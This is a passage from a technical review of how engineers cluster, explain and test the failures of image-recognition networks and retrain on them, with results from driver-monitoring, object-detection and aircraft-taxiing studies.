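One of the networks classified which of eight directions a driver was looking in. HUDD sorted the network's 5,371 failures into 16 groups. Inspecting five images from each group means looking at 80 images, or 1.5% of the failures. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze angle was close to the border between two directions.

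Another group contained eyes that looked straight ahead. None of the eight directions was "centre", so the simulator's ground-truth labels for these eyes had to be wrong. Retraining on more such images would not have helped, because the engineers needed to add a ninth label.

Since the driver images came from simulators, Fahmy and colleagues could compare the groups with the simulators' settings. For three of the networks, they listed setting values at which they expected errors, such as angles on the border between two directions. A group passed their check if the variance of one of these settings within the group was at most half its variance across all failures, and if the group's average for that setting was close to a listed value. The check passed 87% of groups for gaze direction, 88% for head pose and 57% for detecting closed eyes. The closeness requirement was lenient. The listed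 gaze angles were 45 degrees apart, and "close" meant within a quarter of that distance, so half of all possible averages qualified.

HUDD also selects images for retraining. It searches a pool of new images for those whose heatmaps are closest to those of the failures in a group, and people label only these. For a network that recognises traffic signs, people labelled 704 of 9,775 images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, which also duplicates any wrong labels. The network then continues training on these images and its original data.

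The table shows accuracy after retraining. The "random selection" column gives the accuracy of the better of two simpler methods, which apply the same labelling effort to randomly chosen images.

| Task | Before | Random selection | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Closed eyes | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
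| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |

HUDD raised accuracy on facial landmarks by 30 points, but selecting images at random raised it by 29. Across the six tasks, grouping the failures added between 0.3 and 2.1 points over random selection. Even these gains may be overstated, because HUDD chose images that resembled failures in the same test set used to measure them.

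The groups may be more valuable for safety analysis than for retraining. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) explains that each group represents a situation in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers can estimate how often that situation will occur and how much harm it could do, then choose a countermeasure, such as retraining.

### Turning a group into a rule

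An engineer looking at a HUDD group may notice that every face is turned to the left but overlook that the light always comes from the same angle. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) expresses what the images have in common as a rule about simulator settings. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, describe the procedure:

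1. HUDD groups the real images on which the network failed.
2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far, looks for simulated images that belong to one of the groups. It favours images that differ from one another. Otherwise it might produce only people with blue eyes, and eye colour would look like a cause.
3. A second search finds images that belong to the group and that the network gets wrong.
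4. A third search finds similar images that the network gets right.
5. A rule-learning program compares the wrong and right answers and describes what separates them. The rule might be that the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees.
6. The simulator generates more images that satisfy the rule, and the network trains on them.

The fourth step compares the failures with successes, which the error table did not do. If blue eyes are as common among the successes as among the failures, the rule should leave them out.

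In tests on driver-monitoring networks, accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the conditions the rules described, and retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Both figures are maximums, so a typical gain may be much smaller. The rules can cover only features that the simulator can vary. Some of HUDD's groups shared thin, almond-shaped eyes, a feature that users could not control in its eye simulator.

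### Testing a suspected cause

A pattern among failures is only a hypothesis about their cause, because conditions often occur together. At dusk, for example, the light is low, headlights are on and the sun casts long shadows. Researchers faced this difficulty with an aircraft taxiing system when they suspected the plane's own shadow of causing failures.

The engineer can use a renderer to change one condition at a time in the failed scenes. For the white cars in the forest, this means rendering the same 13 scenes with a red car, then with the white car turned around, then with a desert in place of the forest. If most failures disappear when the colour changes but few do when the desert replaces the forest, colour matters and the forest was probably incidental.

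Some failures will disappear whatever the engineer changes. In their searches, Madan and colleagues found that a tiny camera movement can make the difference between a correct answer and an error. The engineer therefore needs a baseline, such as how many failures disappear when the car is moved by a few centimetres, and should blame the colour only if changing it removes clearly more failures than the baseline.

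Engineers should also add the suspected condition to scenes that the model handles correctly and check whether it then fails. Suppose a model fails only when the driver's head is turned and the light comes from a steep angle. Removing either condition prevents the failure, but adding only one to a normal scene does not cause it, so the cause label should name both. An engineer who recorded only "head turned" might gather hundreds of evenly lit images of turned heads that the model already gets right.

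Real photographs are harder to test because the engineer can't render them again. The engineer can instead film the same scene with a lamp on and off, or mask part of the picture, though the mask itself may cause errors.

### What practitioners do

In interviews by Balayn and colleagues, few of the 18 practitioners tested their ideas about what caused the model's failures. They had to decide whether a hypothetical model that recognised rooms for blind people was ready for use. The researchers had planted faults in it. For example, it was trained on professional photographs from the web, whereas users would take everyday pictures at home. Only two participants, both experienced in computer vision, were concerned about natural changes such as darker pictures.

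Only three papers tested a suspected cause directly. To check whether the model associated kitchens with the colour white, one of them hid everything in the picture that wasn't white and looked at whether the model became more confident. Many of the others changed the data or the model, retrained the model and looked for an improvement. An improvement does not confirm the cause, because in HUDD, retraining on randomly selected images raised accuracy on facial landmarks by 29 points without any theory of what was wrong.

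Most participants did not know the research tools for finding failures. They relied on experience and sometimes on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. They also said suspected causes were hard to test. The interviews lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary model, so some participants may test more thoroughly at work. The interviews also took place before the widespread use of multimodal models that can describe a failed image. These models make it easier to propose causes, but the causes still need to be tested.

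## How are labelled failures fed back into training?

One round of the loop may add only a few hundred labelled failures to a detector's 10,000 street training images. If they get too little weight in training, the detector hardly changes, but if they get too much, it may memorise them or get worse in conditions it used to handle.

### How much weight the failures get

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the original data. With a failure set, it minimises a mixture of two averages:

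total loss = (1 − a) · L_ordinary + a · L_failure

The number a is the share of training devoted to failures. It ranges from 0, where the failures have no effect, to 1, where the model trains only on failures. Engineers can set a by choosing how often to draw failures rather than ordinary images. With a = 0.25, a batch of 32 images contains 24 ordinary images and 8 failures on average.

Adding the failures to the original data also sets *a*, the share of training images drawn from the failures. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 original images (2%) show night scenes, and the engineer adds 1,000 night failures. Drawing evenly from all 11,000 images makes *a* equal to 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. The share of night images rises to 1,200/11,000, or about 11%. Setting *a* to 0.5 instead would raise the night share to 51%.

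Day images fall from 98% of the draws to 89% in the first case and 49% in the second. The smaller shift should reduce daytime accuracy only slightly, since all 9,800 day images remain in the data. The loss is likely to grow with a, especially for a small network.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained driving models to avoid a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. In each round, they mixed newly generated scenarios with real driving data to help the models keep their existing abilities. After five rounds, one model's collision-free rate on held-out generated scenarios had risen from 39% to 76.5%, and another's from 26.1% to 57.9%.

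### What happens to the probabilities

Retraining can also distort a model's confidence scores. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Adding night images doesn't necessarily affect calibration if they contain people and bushes in the usual proportions, but a failure set usually has different proportions because the engineer chose images that the detector got wrong.

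Suppose the night images contain 1,000 dim shapes, 200 pedestrians and 800 bushes, and the detector misses 150 of the pedestrians. The engineer adds four similar images for each miss, so the training set now has 800 pedestrians and 800 bushes. The detector may then learn to report a 50% chance that a dim shape is a pedestrian, when only 20% of the dim shapes in the original images were.

If the proportions are the only thing that changed, a formula corrects the output:

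corrected odds = reported odds × (odds in use / odds in training)

The odds of a pedestrian are 0.25 in use and 1 in training, so the software multiplies the detector's reported odds by 0.25. A reported probability of 0.8 is equivalent to odds of 4, which the correction reduces to odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. But the added pedestrians are harder to see than average, and the formula doesn't account for this. A safer method is to compare the new detector's scores with its success rate on held-out images in their natural proportions, and adjust the scores to match.

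Retraining on missed detections thus works partly like lowering the confidence threshold, so engineers should compare the old and new detectors at the same false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by pairing each scenario with one that had no pedestrian, which kept unnecessary braking at or below 1.3%. Without these pairs, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately.

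### Retraining procedures

Retraining from scratch starts with random weights and uses both the original images and the labelled failures throughout. The model is therefore unlikely to lose accuracy on the original images, but this method takes at least as much compute as the original training and requires all the original data.

Fine-tuning with replay, which mixes old images into the new ones, is cheaper:

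1. Load the current model and choose a small learning rate, so that each update changes the weights only slightly.
2. Fill every batch with failures and replayed old images in the proportion set by a.
3. Save a copy of the model at intervals and test it on both the new and the old conditions.
4. Discard copies whose error in the old conditions exceeds a limit, and keep the remaining copy that does best on the new ones.

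Luo and colleagues set that limit at 10% above the original model's error. If there is room to replay only some old images, the choice of images matters. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a study of drones that learn new kinds of object one after another, compares several rules for choosing them. One replays the 200 images with the lowest recall from a pool of up to 800. Another favours images on which recall has dropped since the model learned them.

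Oversampling draws each failure more often, while reweighting multiplies its loss by a factor w. With N ordinary images and M failures, both give

a = w·M / (N + w·M)

Suppose each failure counts w times as much as an ordinary image in training, and a is the failures' share of the total weight. With 1,000 failures and 10,000 ordinary images, w = 10 gives a = 0.5. With only 50 failures, w would have to be 200 to give the same share, and the model could memorise those 50 images.

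An engineer who can generate images can instead generate more of the kinds the model fails on most. Luo and colleagues divided their scenarios into four difficulty levels and allocated the next round's images in proportion to each level's failure rate. If the rates were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the levels would receive 50%, 25%, 17% and 8% of the new images. A minimum allocation keeps every level in the training data, even after the model stops failing on it.

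Minimax adversarial training searches for new failures during training. With weights w and a distribution p over conditions v, the aim is

min over w of [ max over p of the average loss L(w, v) for v drawn from p ]

The software searches for conditions where the model's loss is high, renders images under those conditions, trains the model on them and searches again with the updated model. Ruan and colleagues' viewpoint-invariant adversarial training follows this scheme. Repeating the search keeps the failures current but adds computation, and training may concentrate on views that a real camera rarely captures.

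The remaining option is to change only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B·A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the narrow matrices have a shorter side of 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing B·A restores the old model exactly, but while B·A is in place it affects how the model processes every image, so the engineer still has to test the model under the old conditions.

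### Retrieving similar images

Training a model on a few failures rarely enables it to handle a lighting or viewpoint condition in general. When Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on unusual poses of 30 objects, it learned to recognize those objects but still failed on most poses of new ones. Engineers therefore make a small set of failures larger and more varied before training on it.

Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, did this by retrieving real photographs. They chose 160 ImageNet categories on which good classifiers did poorly and collected the test images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. They used 1,031 of these failures as seeds and set aside another 719 for testing. They then proceeded as follows:

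1. They searched the photo site Flickr for the category names and gathered about 950,000 images. The labels were unreliable, because a search for "king snake" also returns pictures without one.
2. They removed photographs that were too similar to any test image.
3. They passed every image through DINO, a network trained without labels, which turns it into a list of numbers. Similar images have lists that are close together.
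4. For each seed, they took 46 of the closest photographs found under the same category name, or 47,426 in total.
5. They added these to ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch.

The new network recognised 29.6% of the 719 held-out failures, compared with 20.2% when the same number of random images from the Flickr collection were added instead. These percentages count only corrected failures, but the published accuracies can also be used to calculate how many of 949 images the original network classified correctly and the new one got wrong.

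| Images added | Failures repaired (of 719) | New errors (of 949) | ImageNet accuracy, 160 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 62.9% |
| 47,426 random | 145 | 113 | 63.9% |
| All 952,022 | 166 | 217 | 49.2% |
| 47,426 similar | 213 | 97 | 64.6% |

Retrieval repaired 213 failures and caused 97 new errors, a net gain of 116 images. Random selection had a net gain of only 32. Some of the repairs and new errors probably have nothing to do with the added images, because two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights also disagree on some pictures. None of the comparisons includes such a second network, so the comparison with random selection is more informative than the rise from zero.

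Adding the whole collection reduced accuracy by almost 14 points. Singla and colleagues had lowered the weight of every image in the 160 categories so that each category counted as much as before. But the Flickr images outnumbered the original ones by more than four to one, so the original images, which had the reliable labels, carried less than a fifth of each category's weight.

Retrieval works better for some failures than others. In a separate test on pictures of common objects in settings such as night or snow, the retrieved images matched the object far more often than the setting. DINO matched both better than the other networks did, but a search from an image of a cyclist at dusk may still return many cyclists at noon, so engineers would have to check the lighting in the retrieved images as well as the object.

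### Mixing altered images

If no large collection is available, software can alter the existing images so that they resemble the failures. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) used the failures to choose alterations from three basic operations (stretching the contrast, rotating, and inverting bright pixels) and four combinations of these.

For each failure, the software blends altered copies of the image and adjusts the weight of each copy so that the network classifies the blend correctly. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the weights from all the failures. During retraining, it draws two sets of weights from this mixture for every image, old or new, and uses them to make two blends. The loss penalises misclassifying the unaltered image and any disagreement between the network's predictions for that image and its blends.

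Ren and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They degraded the test pictures with one fixed blend of the seven operations, used 1,000 of the resulting failures for the repair, and measured accuracy on the remaining failures.

| Method | Trained on failures only | Trained on failures and original data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.7% | 15.4% |
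| AugMix (random blends) | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Guided blends | 26.9% | 27.2% |

Plain fine-tuning repaired few of the unseen failures, even though they came from the same degradation as the failures used for training. When the original data was included, guidance added less than a point to AugMix, so most of the improvement came from the blending itself. Guidance helped more when the original data was missing. On three other degradations, the guided network scored between 19% and 23%.

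The test also favoured the method, because the repair used the same operations that had degraded the pictures. Engineers rarely have a list of operations that reproduces a natural change in lighting, such as dusk. Ren and colleagues report accuracy only on degraded pictures, so it is unclear how the repair affected accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Generating images of the failing attribute

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates new images instead. It looks for attributes, such as red hair, that appear in under 5% of the images and on which accuracy is at least one point below average. It extracts the outlines from a training photograph and uses a diffusion model to create a version with the failing attribute, to which the original label should still apply. A vision-language model then filters the images by checking both the attribute and the label, and about 70% to 80% pass.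 The filter is needed because the generator sometimes changes the wrong thing, as when it turned the background red instead of the hair.

One task was to decide whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Adding 1,000 generated images to 80,000 real ones raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 90.7% to 91.7%. A vision transformer improved from 85.1% to 87.7%, and a network with CLIP's design from 89.9% to 90.7%. With images generated from prompts alone, the ResNet-18 reached only 90.9%.

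It is less clear that the gains came from fixing the chosen weaknesses. Adding 10,000 images raised the share of red-haired people in the training data from 3% to about 14%. The ResNet-18 then classified 567 of the 621 red-haired people in the validation set correctly, up from 559. That 1.3-point gain is barely larger than the 1.0-point gain across all faces. In a second task, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.9% to 74.8%, but that is only five more correct answers out of 103.

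*SafeFix* also used the same validation images to choose the attributes and to measure the improvement, so it had no held-out test. In another experiment, red hair was not a diagnosed weakness of the CLIP model, and adding red-haired faces to its training data lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.8 points. The researchers take this as a reason to diagnose weaknesses before generating data, though a change that small could be chance.

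The method suits lighting failures better than viewpoint failures because it keeps the outlines of the original photograph. It could recolour a street to look like dusk, for example, but couldn't show the street from a higher camera.

### Forgetting and overfitting

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train only on new material, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 85% for detectors fine-tuned on new kinds of object alone. Two methods with a full replay memory reduced it to 54% and 49%. A new kind of object is a bigger change than a new light level, so these figures probably overstate how much a detector retrained on dusk images would forget. Still, researchers who retrained the aircraft taxiing system found regressions.

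Replaying earlier training images can require a lot of storage. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) describes networks that forgot earlier random augmentations as they trained on later ones. Replaying stored images helped, but the best results required keeping more than half of the augmented images. The researchers therefore saved earlier copies of the network's weights and used those instead.

Training on rendered failures can also teach the model to recognise rendering artefacts. Suppose every rendered night image contains a pedestrian, while only one in five real images does. An artefact such as slightly too smooth asphalt then predicts a pedestrian, and the detector can reduce its loss by learning that clue. It will do well on new rendered images but gain little on real ones.

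The remedy is to choose training images so that the renderer's style doesn't help the detector predict the label. Luo and colleagues included rendered versions of the original scenes with nothing inserted, alongside the paired scenes without pedestrians and real driving data. An engineer retraining a detector on rendered dusk scenes should likewise render some day scenes and some empty night streets. A test on held-out real photographs can then show whether the detector has learned the effects of dusk or the renderer's style.

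### Spill-over between conditions

A training change meant to help with lighting can also affect how a model handles pose. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) studied this using labels for 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Annotators compared each photograph with three typical images of the same category and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background or brightness. The team then trained many ResNet-50 models, varying only the strength of one augmentation and the random seed.

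Random colour changes, called colour jitter, made the networks more robust to differences in colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Blurring helped with texture but also increased sensitivity to pose. Random cropping helped with pose and partly visible objects but hurt performance on unusual subtypes, such as a minivan in the car category.

The measure behind these results is relative:

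error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

If colour jitter lowers the overall error from 20% to 18% and the error on unusual poses stays at 20%, the ratio of pose error to overall error rises from 1 to 1.11. The network is no worse at recognising unusual poses, but they now account for a larger share of its mistakes. *ImageNet-X* therefore shows that the balance of errors shifted, which doesn't establish that accuracy on unusual poses fell. The evidence on brightness is also limited, because brightness was the main difference in only 168 of the photographs, compared with about 15,000 for pose.

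An engineer retraining a model for dusk should therefore report the error rate for each condition before and after retraining, including conditions that seem unrelated to dusk. The engineer can then use the error rates to check whether any condition got worse, and the ratios to decide which one needs attention next.

### Other sensors and relighting

Retraining can't help if the camera recorded almost no light from a pedestrian. A simple check is to brighten the raw file and show it to several people. If none of them can find the pedestrian, the car needs better headlights, a longer exposure, or a sensor such as lidar or a thermal camera.

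If an image contains the information a detector needs but looks unlike its training data, software can alter the image before detection. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, adapted a diffusion model to replace a scene's light with neutral, even light. They tested it on synthetic street scenes with a detector trained only on clear daylight images. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall.

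| Condition | Without relighting | With relighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.681 | 0.855 |
| Rain | 0.904 | 0.871 |
| Overcast | 0.942 | 0.866 |
| Sunset | 0.927 | 0.864 |

Relighting helped greatly in fog, where the detector was failing, but did harm everywhere else. The researchers therefore propose switching it on only when the detector's highest confidence in a frame drops below 0.3, and off again above 0.5. Under this rule, one clearly visible car would keep relighting switched off even if the detector missed a dim pedestrian beside it. The researchers tested the switch only on recorded confidence values, not while it was controlling a car.

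In a driving simulator, on a track with about 90 traffic cones per lap, continuous relighting reduced the collision rate at night from 32.6% to 24.6%, close to the daytime rate of 22.5%. The sunset results are inconsistent. In one comparison, there were 19 collisions per lap with relighting and 30 without, but in another there were 30 with continuous relighting. The generator also adds false details and raises the processing time from 2 to 62 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost a metre in 62 milliseconds.

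The driving tests included no detector retrained on night images, so these experiments don't show that relighting is better than retraining. The method's best result on real photographs came from a detector trained on relit images, so it depended on changing both the input and the detector. That detector reached an average precision of 87.1%, compared with 76.6% for an earlier enhancement method.

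### Correcting a robot's view

A robot with a moved camera may need only a small correction between its image processing and the rest of the model. The correction by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier acts on the features, the lists of 2,048 numbers that describe each patch of the image:

new feature = (1 + γ) · feature + β

Each of the 2,048 positions has its own γ and β, shared across all patches, so there are 4,096 numbers to learn. The larger correction applies a LoRA update to only the image-processing part of the model and reached 90.8% success from new viewpoints. A LoRA update to the whole model has about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers and reached 90.3%.

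Adjusting the parts that plan and move the arm brought no further gain, which is more evidence that the fault lay in the image processing. The larger correction's success rate fell from 94.6% for small camera shifts to 87.9% for large ones. Most of the tests were in simulation. When a robot's camera will stay in its new position, recording one demonstration per task takes much less work than collecting a failure set. A robot whose camera moves often would need a new correction each time, or a model trained on many viewpoints from the start.

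## Does training on failures beat adding more varied data?

An engineer adding 1,000 training images can choose ones that make the detector fail, or draw them at random from every condition the detector should handle. Three simulation studies are relevant to this choice. Training on failure images worked much better than training on cropped and flipped copies of old images. Failure images had a smaller advantage over an equal number of new, varied images, and in one experiment they made the model clearly worse.

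### Failures against crops, flips and blur

Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet, a small model designed to detect cars in real-time driving, on 1,500 synthetic road scenes. They tested it on another 750, where it reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall, both averaged over the images. They then searched for scenes it got wrong by varying 14 settings, including the road, the cars' positions, and the brightness, contrast and colour of the picture.

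They collected 1,500 failures with each of four search methods, then added half of each group to the training set and used the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed failures from all four methods. For comparison, they trained another detector with standard augmentation, cropping and blurring half of the original training images and flipping some of those.

The table gives the gains over the original detector in percentage points, averaged over the five test sets.

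| Data used | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips and blur | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failures from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Failures from Halton sampling | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Failures from cross-entropy sampling | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures from random sampling, kept a minimum distance apart | 14.9 | 14.3 |

(The paper's text gives 14.6 for the gain in recall with Halton sampling, but its detailed results average to 13.3.)

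Training on the failure images clearly beat standard augmentation, by about ten points in precision, but standard augmentation adds little variety. Crops and flips reuse the same 1,500 scenes, whereas each failure set added 750 new ones. The standard alterations also left brightness, contrast and colour unchanged, while the search for failures varied all three. The gain could therefore come from the new scenes, the more varied lighting, or the choice of failures.

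To separate the effect of training on failures from the effect of adding varied data, the experiment needed a detector trained on 750 new scenes chosen without regard to the original detector's answers. Such scenes would have been easy to get, because the generator labels every image automatically. Random sampling found about one failure in 97 images, so finding 750 failures takes about 73,000 images, and the search discards 99% of them. With automatic labels, an engineer could also train on all 73,000 images, which include the same 750 failures. That would take far more training time, so the search is most useful when training time is the main constraint.

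### Test images chosen because the model failed

Every test image in that comparison was one the original detector had got wrong, so the test favours any other model, even one that is no better overall.

Suppose 300 images in a pool of 10,000 are too hard for every version of a detector. On another 400, the result depends on luck in training, and each version fails on a random half. The original then fails on 300 + 200 = 500 images. A second version, trained on the same data from different starting weights, also fails on 500, but it gets right 100 of the 200 images that the original failed on by chance. It therefore scores 20% on the original's 500 failures, where the original scores zero by construction, even though the two versions are equally accurate on the full pool.

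Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Dreossi and colleagues' original detector still found many of the cars in the images that counted as failures, and its precision on the five test sets ranged from 37% to 74%. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the gain over those figures, and it may explain much of the 4.9 points from crops and flips.

The gap between the retrained detectors is more trustworthy, because none of them influenced the choice of test images. It also held when the test failures came from a different search method. On the failures from cross-entropy sampling, which were the hardest, the detector trained on randomly found failures had a precision of 59%, compared with 39% for the one trained on crops and flips. So what the detector learned applied beyond one search method, though all the images came from the same generator.

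The benefit on ordinary images could only be small. If about 1% of them are failures, a 15-point gain on those adds 0.15 points to the overall average. After training on 750 random failures, the detector's precision on the original test set rose from 98.5% to 98.7%, and its recall from 98.4% to 99.1%.

### Three rounds of search

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the loop of finding failures and retraining on them, using random sampling for the search. In each round they tried four amounts of added data, from 8% to 50% of the original training set, and searched for failures of the best resulting detector. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. They stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours.

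These times are better evidence than the scores on failure sets, because each search samples randomly from the whole condition space and looks for the new detector's own failures. If every search tested images at the same speed and stopped at the same number of failures, the failure rate fell to about a quarter of the original after two rounds (6/26) and to less than an eighth after three (6/50). Dreossi and colleagues treat the growing difficulty of finding failures as an informal measure of assurance. It suggests that retraining worked, but they didn't run a comparison loop that added ordinary images, so the times can't show whether the added images had to be failures.

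Later rounds partly undid earlier repairs. The table shows the precision of the best detector from each round on the failures collected in each search.

| Detector | First failures | Second failures | Third failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After round 2 | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

The best detector from round 3 dropped by only one to three points on the older failures. The other three from that round did worse, with 71% to 75% precision on the first failures. Precision on the ordinary test set stayed above 98% throughout, so that test did not reveal the problem. An engineer who repeats the loop should therefore keep every earlier failure set as a regression test.

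### Generalising a single failure

Fremont and colleagues used the same detector to test Scenic, their language for describing scenes, and made a fairer comparison. They trained squeezeDet on 4,000 general images of one to four cars, rendered with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its precision was 86% on sunny scenes at noon and 73% on rainy scenes at midnight, while its recall hardly changed. In bad conditions, the detector reported more false or badly placed boxes but found nearly as many cars. The two test sets differed in both light and weather, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered precision.

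For retraining, they began with one failure, a picture of a single car seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the detector reported three cars. They rendered 150 variations for each of several features, to see which ones mattered:

- Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80%.
- Slightly moving and turning the car raised it to 63%.
- Changing the background raised it to only 51%.

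Further variations suggested that the failure came from the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera. Among close cars, the car's model made little difference. Fremont and colleagues therefore wrote two general scenarios, one for any close car and one for a close car at a shallow angle. For each scenario, they made a training set by replacing 400 of the 4,000 original images with images from that scenario. A third training set instead used 400 cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failure. The test set contained 400 general images not chosen for difficulty.

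| Replacement for 10% of the training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the failure | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The first row is the varied-data condition, because those 400 images were general scenes with one car. Replacing them with images of close cars raised precision by 4.5 points without enlarging the training set. Four hundred copies of a single picture made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to them.

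The narrower scenario matched the diagnosed failure more closely but helped less. Fremont and colleagues suggest the detector may have overfitted to the restricted range of angles. A training scenario may therefore need to be broader than the failure it is meant to fix.

However, the share of cars missed rose from 7.3% to 8.4%, an increase of about one seventh, and in driving, missing a vehicle is usually worse than a false alarm. Precision may have improved partly because the detector reports fewer boxes. The differences are also modest compared with the random variation between training runs. In another experiment with this detector, precision on ordinary images varied by two to four points between runs.

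That other experiment is more statistically reliable, because Fremont and colleagues averaged it over eight training runs. They took 5,000 images from an existing synthetic collection and replaced 250 with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while precision on ordinary scenes stayed at about 73%. A follow-up with 1,000 images of two cars tested larger shares of overlapping cars. Recall on overlapping cars was 82.1% when the training set had no such images, 86.9% when they made up a tenth of it, 89.7% at a fifth and 90.1% at three tenths. Most of the gain came from the first 200 overlapping-car images. The researchers had chosen overlapping cars as an obvious difficulty, so they got this gain without searching for failures.

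### An aircraft that loses the centreline

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two strategies in a complete control system, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A handwritten controller then turns these estimates into a steering angle.

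Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers tested it in a flight simulator, starting at random points along 2,000 metres of runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the line and up to 30 degrees off course. They varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, as well as the clouds and rain. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

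The researchers reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. All the failures therefore came from the network. They then plotted the results against each setting to find out what caused the failures, and found three clear patterns.

TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning but did well later in the morning. The researchers attributed the failures to dim light but did not test that separately.

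Results were erratic on clear afternoons, even though the pictures were bright, because of the aircraft's own shadow. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across the runway as the afternoon goes on. Clouds make it much fainter. The researchers confirmed the cause by repeating the runs under a clear sky, varying only the time of day, once with shadows and once with the simulator's shadows switched off. The fluctuations disappeared without shadows.

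The aircraft veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses it and hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers first ignored these findings and generated a new training set, the same size as the original, by drawing random settings from the whole condition space. They generated a second set with Halton sampling. For a third, they used their findings about position, taking half of the images from the stretch around the intersection, up from a fifth, and 35% from the first 400 metres, where the network was also weak. They trained a new network on each set.

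| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Varied, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weak stretches over-represented | 86% | 0.5% |

Varied data accounted for most of the improvement. It made the results consistent throughout the day and under every type of cloud, without anyone choosing images for dim light or shadows. The comparison somewhat favours varied data, because the training images and the test runs came from the same description of the same runway, and a test at another airport would have been harder.

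Over-representing the intersection in training helped. The aircraft now rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the line. Over the rest of the runway, tracking was worse than with either varied set. An average can rise despite such a loss. For example, if the success rate rises from 40% to 75% on the weakest fifth of the runway and falls from 93.75% to 88.75% on the other four fifths, the overall rate rises from 83% to 86%.

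The difference between the last two rates for leaving the runway, 0.6% and 0.5%, could be chance. In about 4,000 runs, those rates amount to 24 and 20 runs, and chance alone typically moves a count of 24 up or down by about five. The difference between 83% and 86% is too large to be chance in the test runs, but it could also come from training, because training the same network twice can give different results and the researchers report only one network for each set.

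In another experiment, they took the network that had reached 82%, enlarged its training data by 20% with one of three kinds of image, and continued training it.

| Added images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| More varied images | 85% |
| Failures learned by cross-entropy sampling | 82% |
| Intersection images | 73% |

In this case, the targeted images helped less than more varied ones. The cross-entropy search had converged on the right place, with 79% of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, but training on its images brought no improvement. Training on images taken only around the intersection lowered performance by nine points.

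The share of intersection images can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained from scratch had a larger share in its training data and reached 86%. One possible reason is that the hidden markings leave too little in the picture to show where the aircraft is, so the network learned details that led to errors elsewhere. Another possible reason is that the researchers also added the special images to the validation set in this experiment, which may have favoured versions of the network that suited the intersection. They had kept the validation set general for the 86% network.

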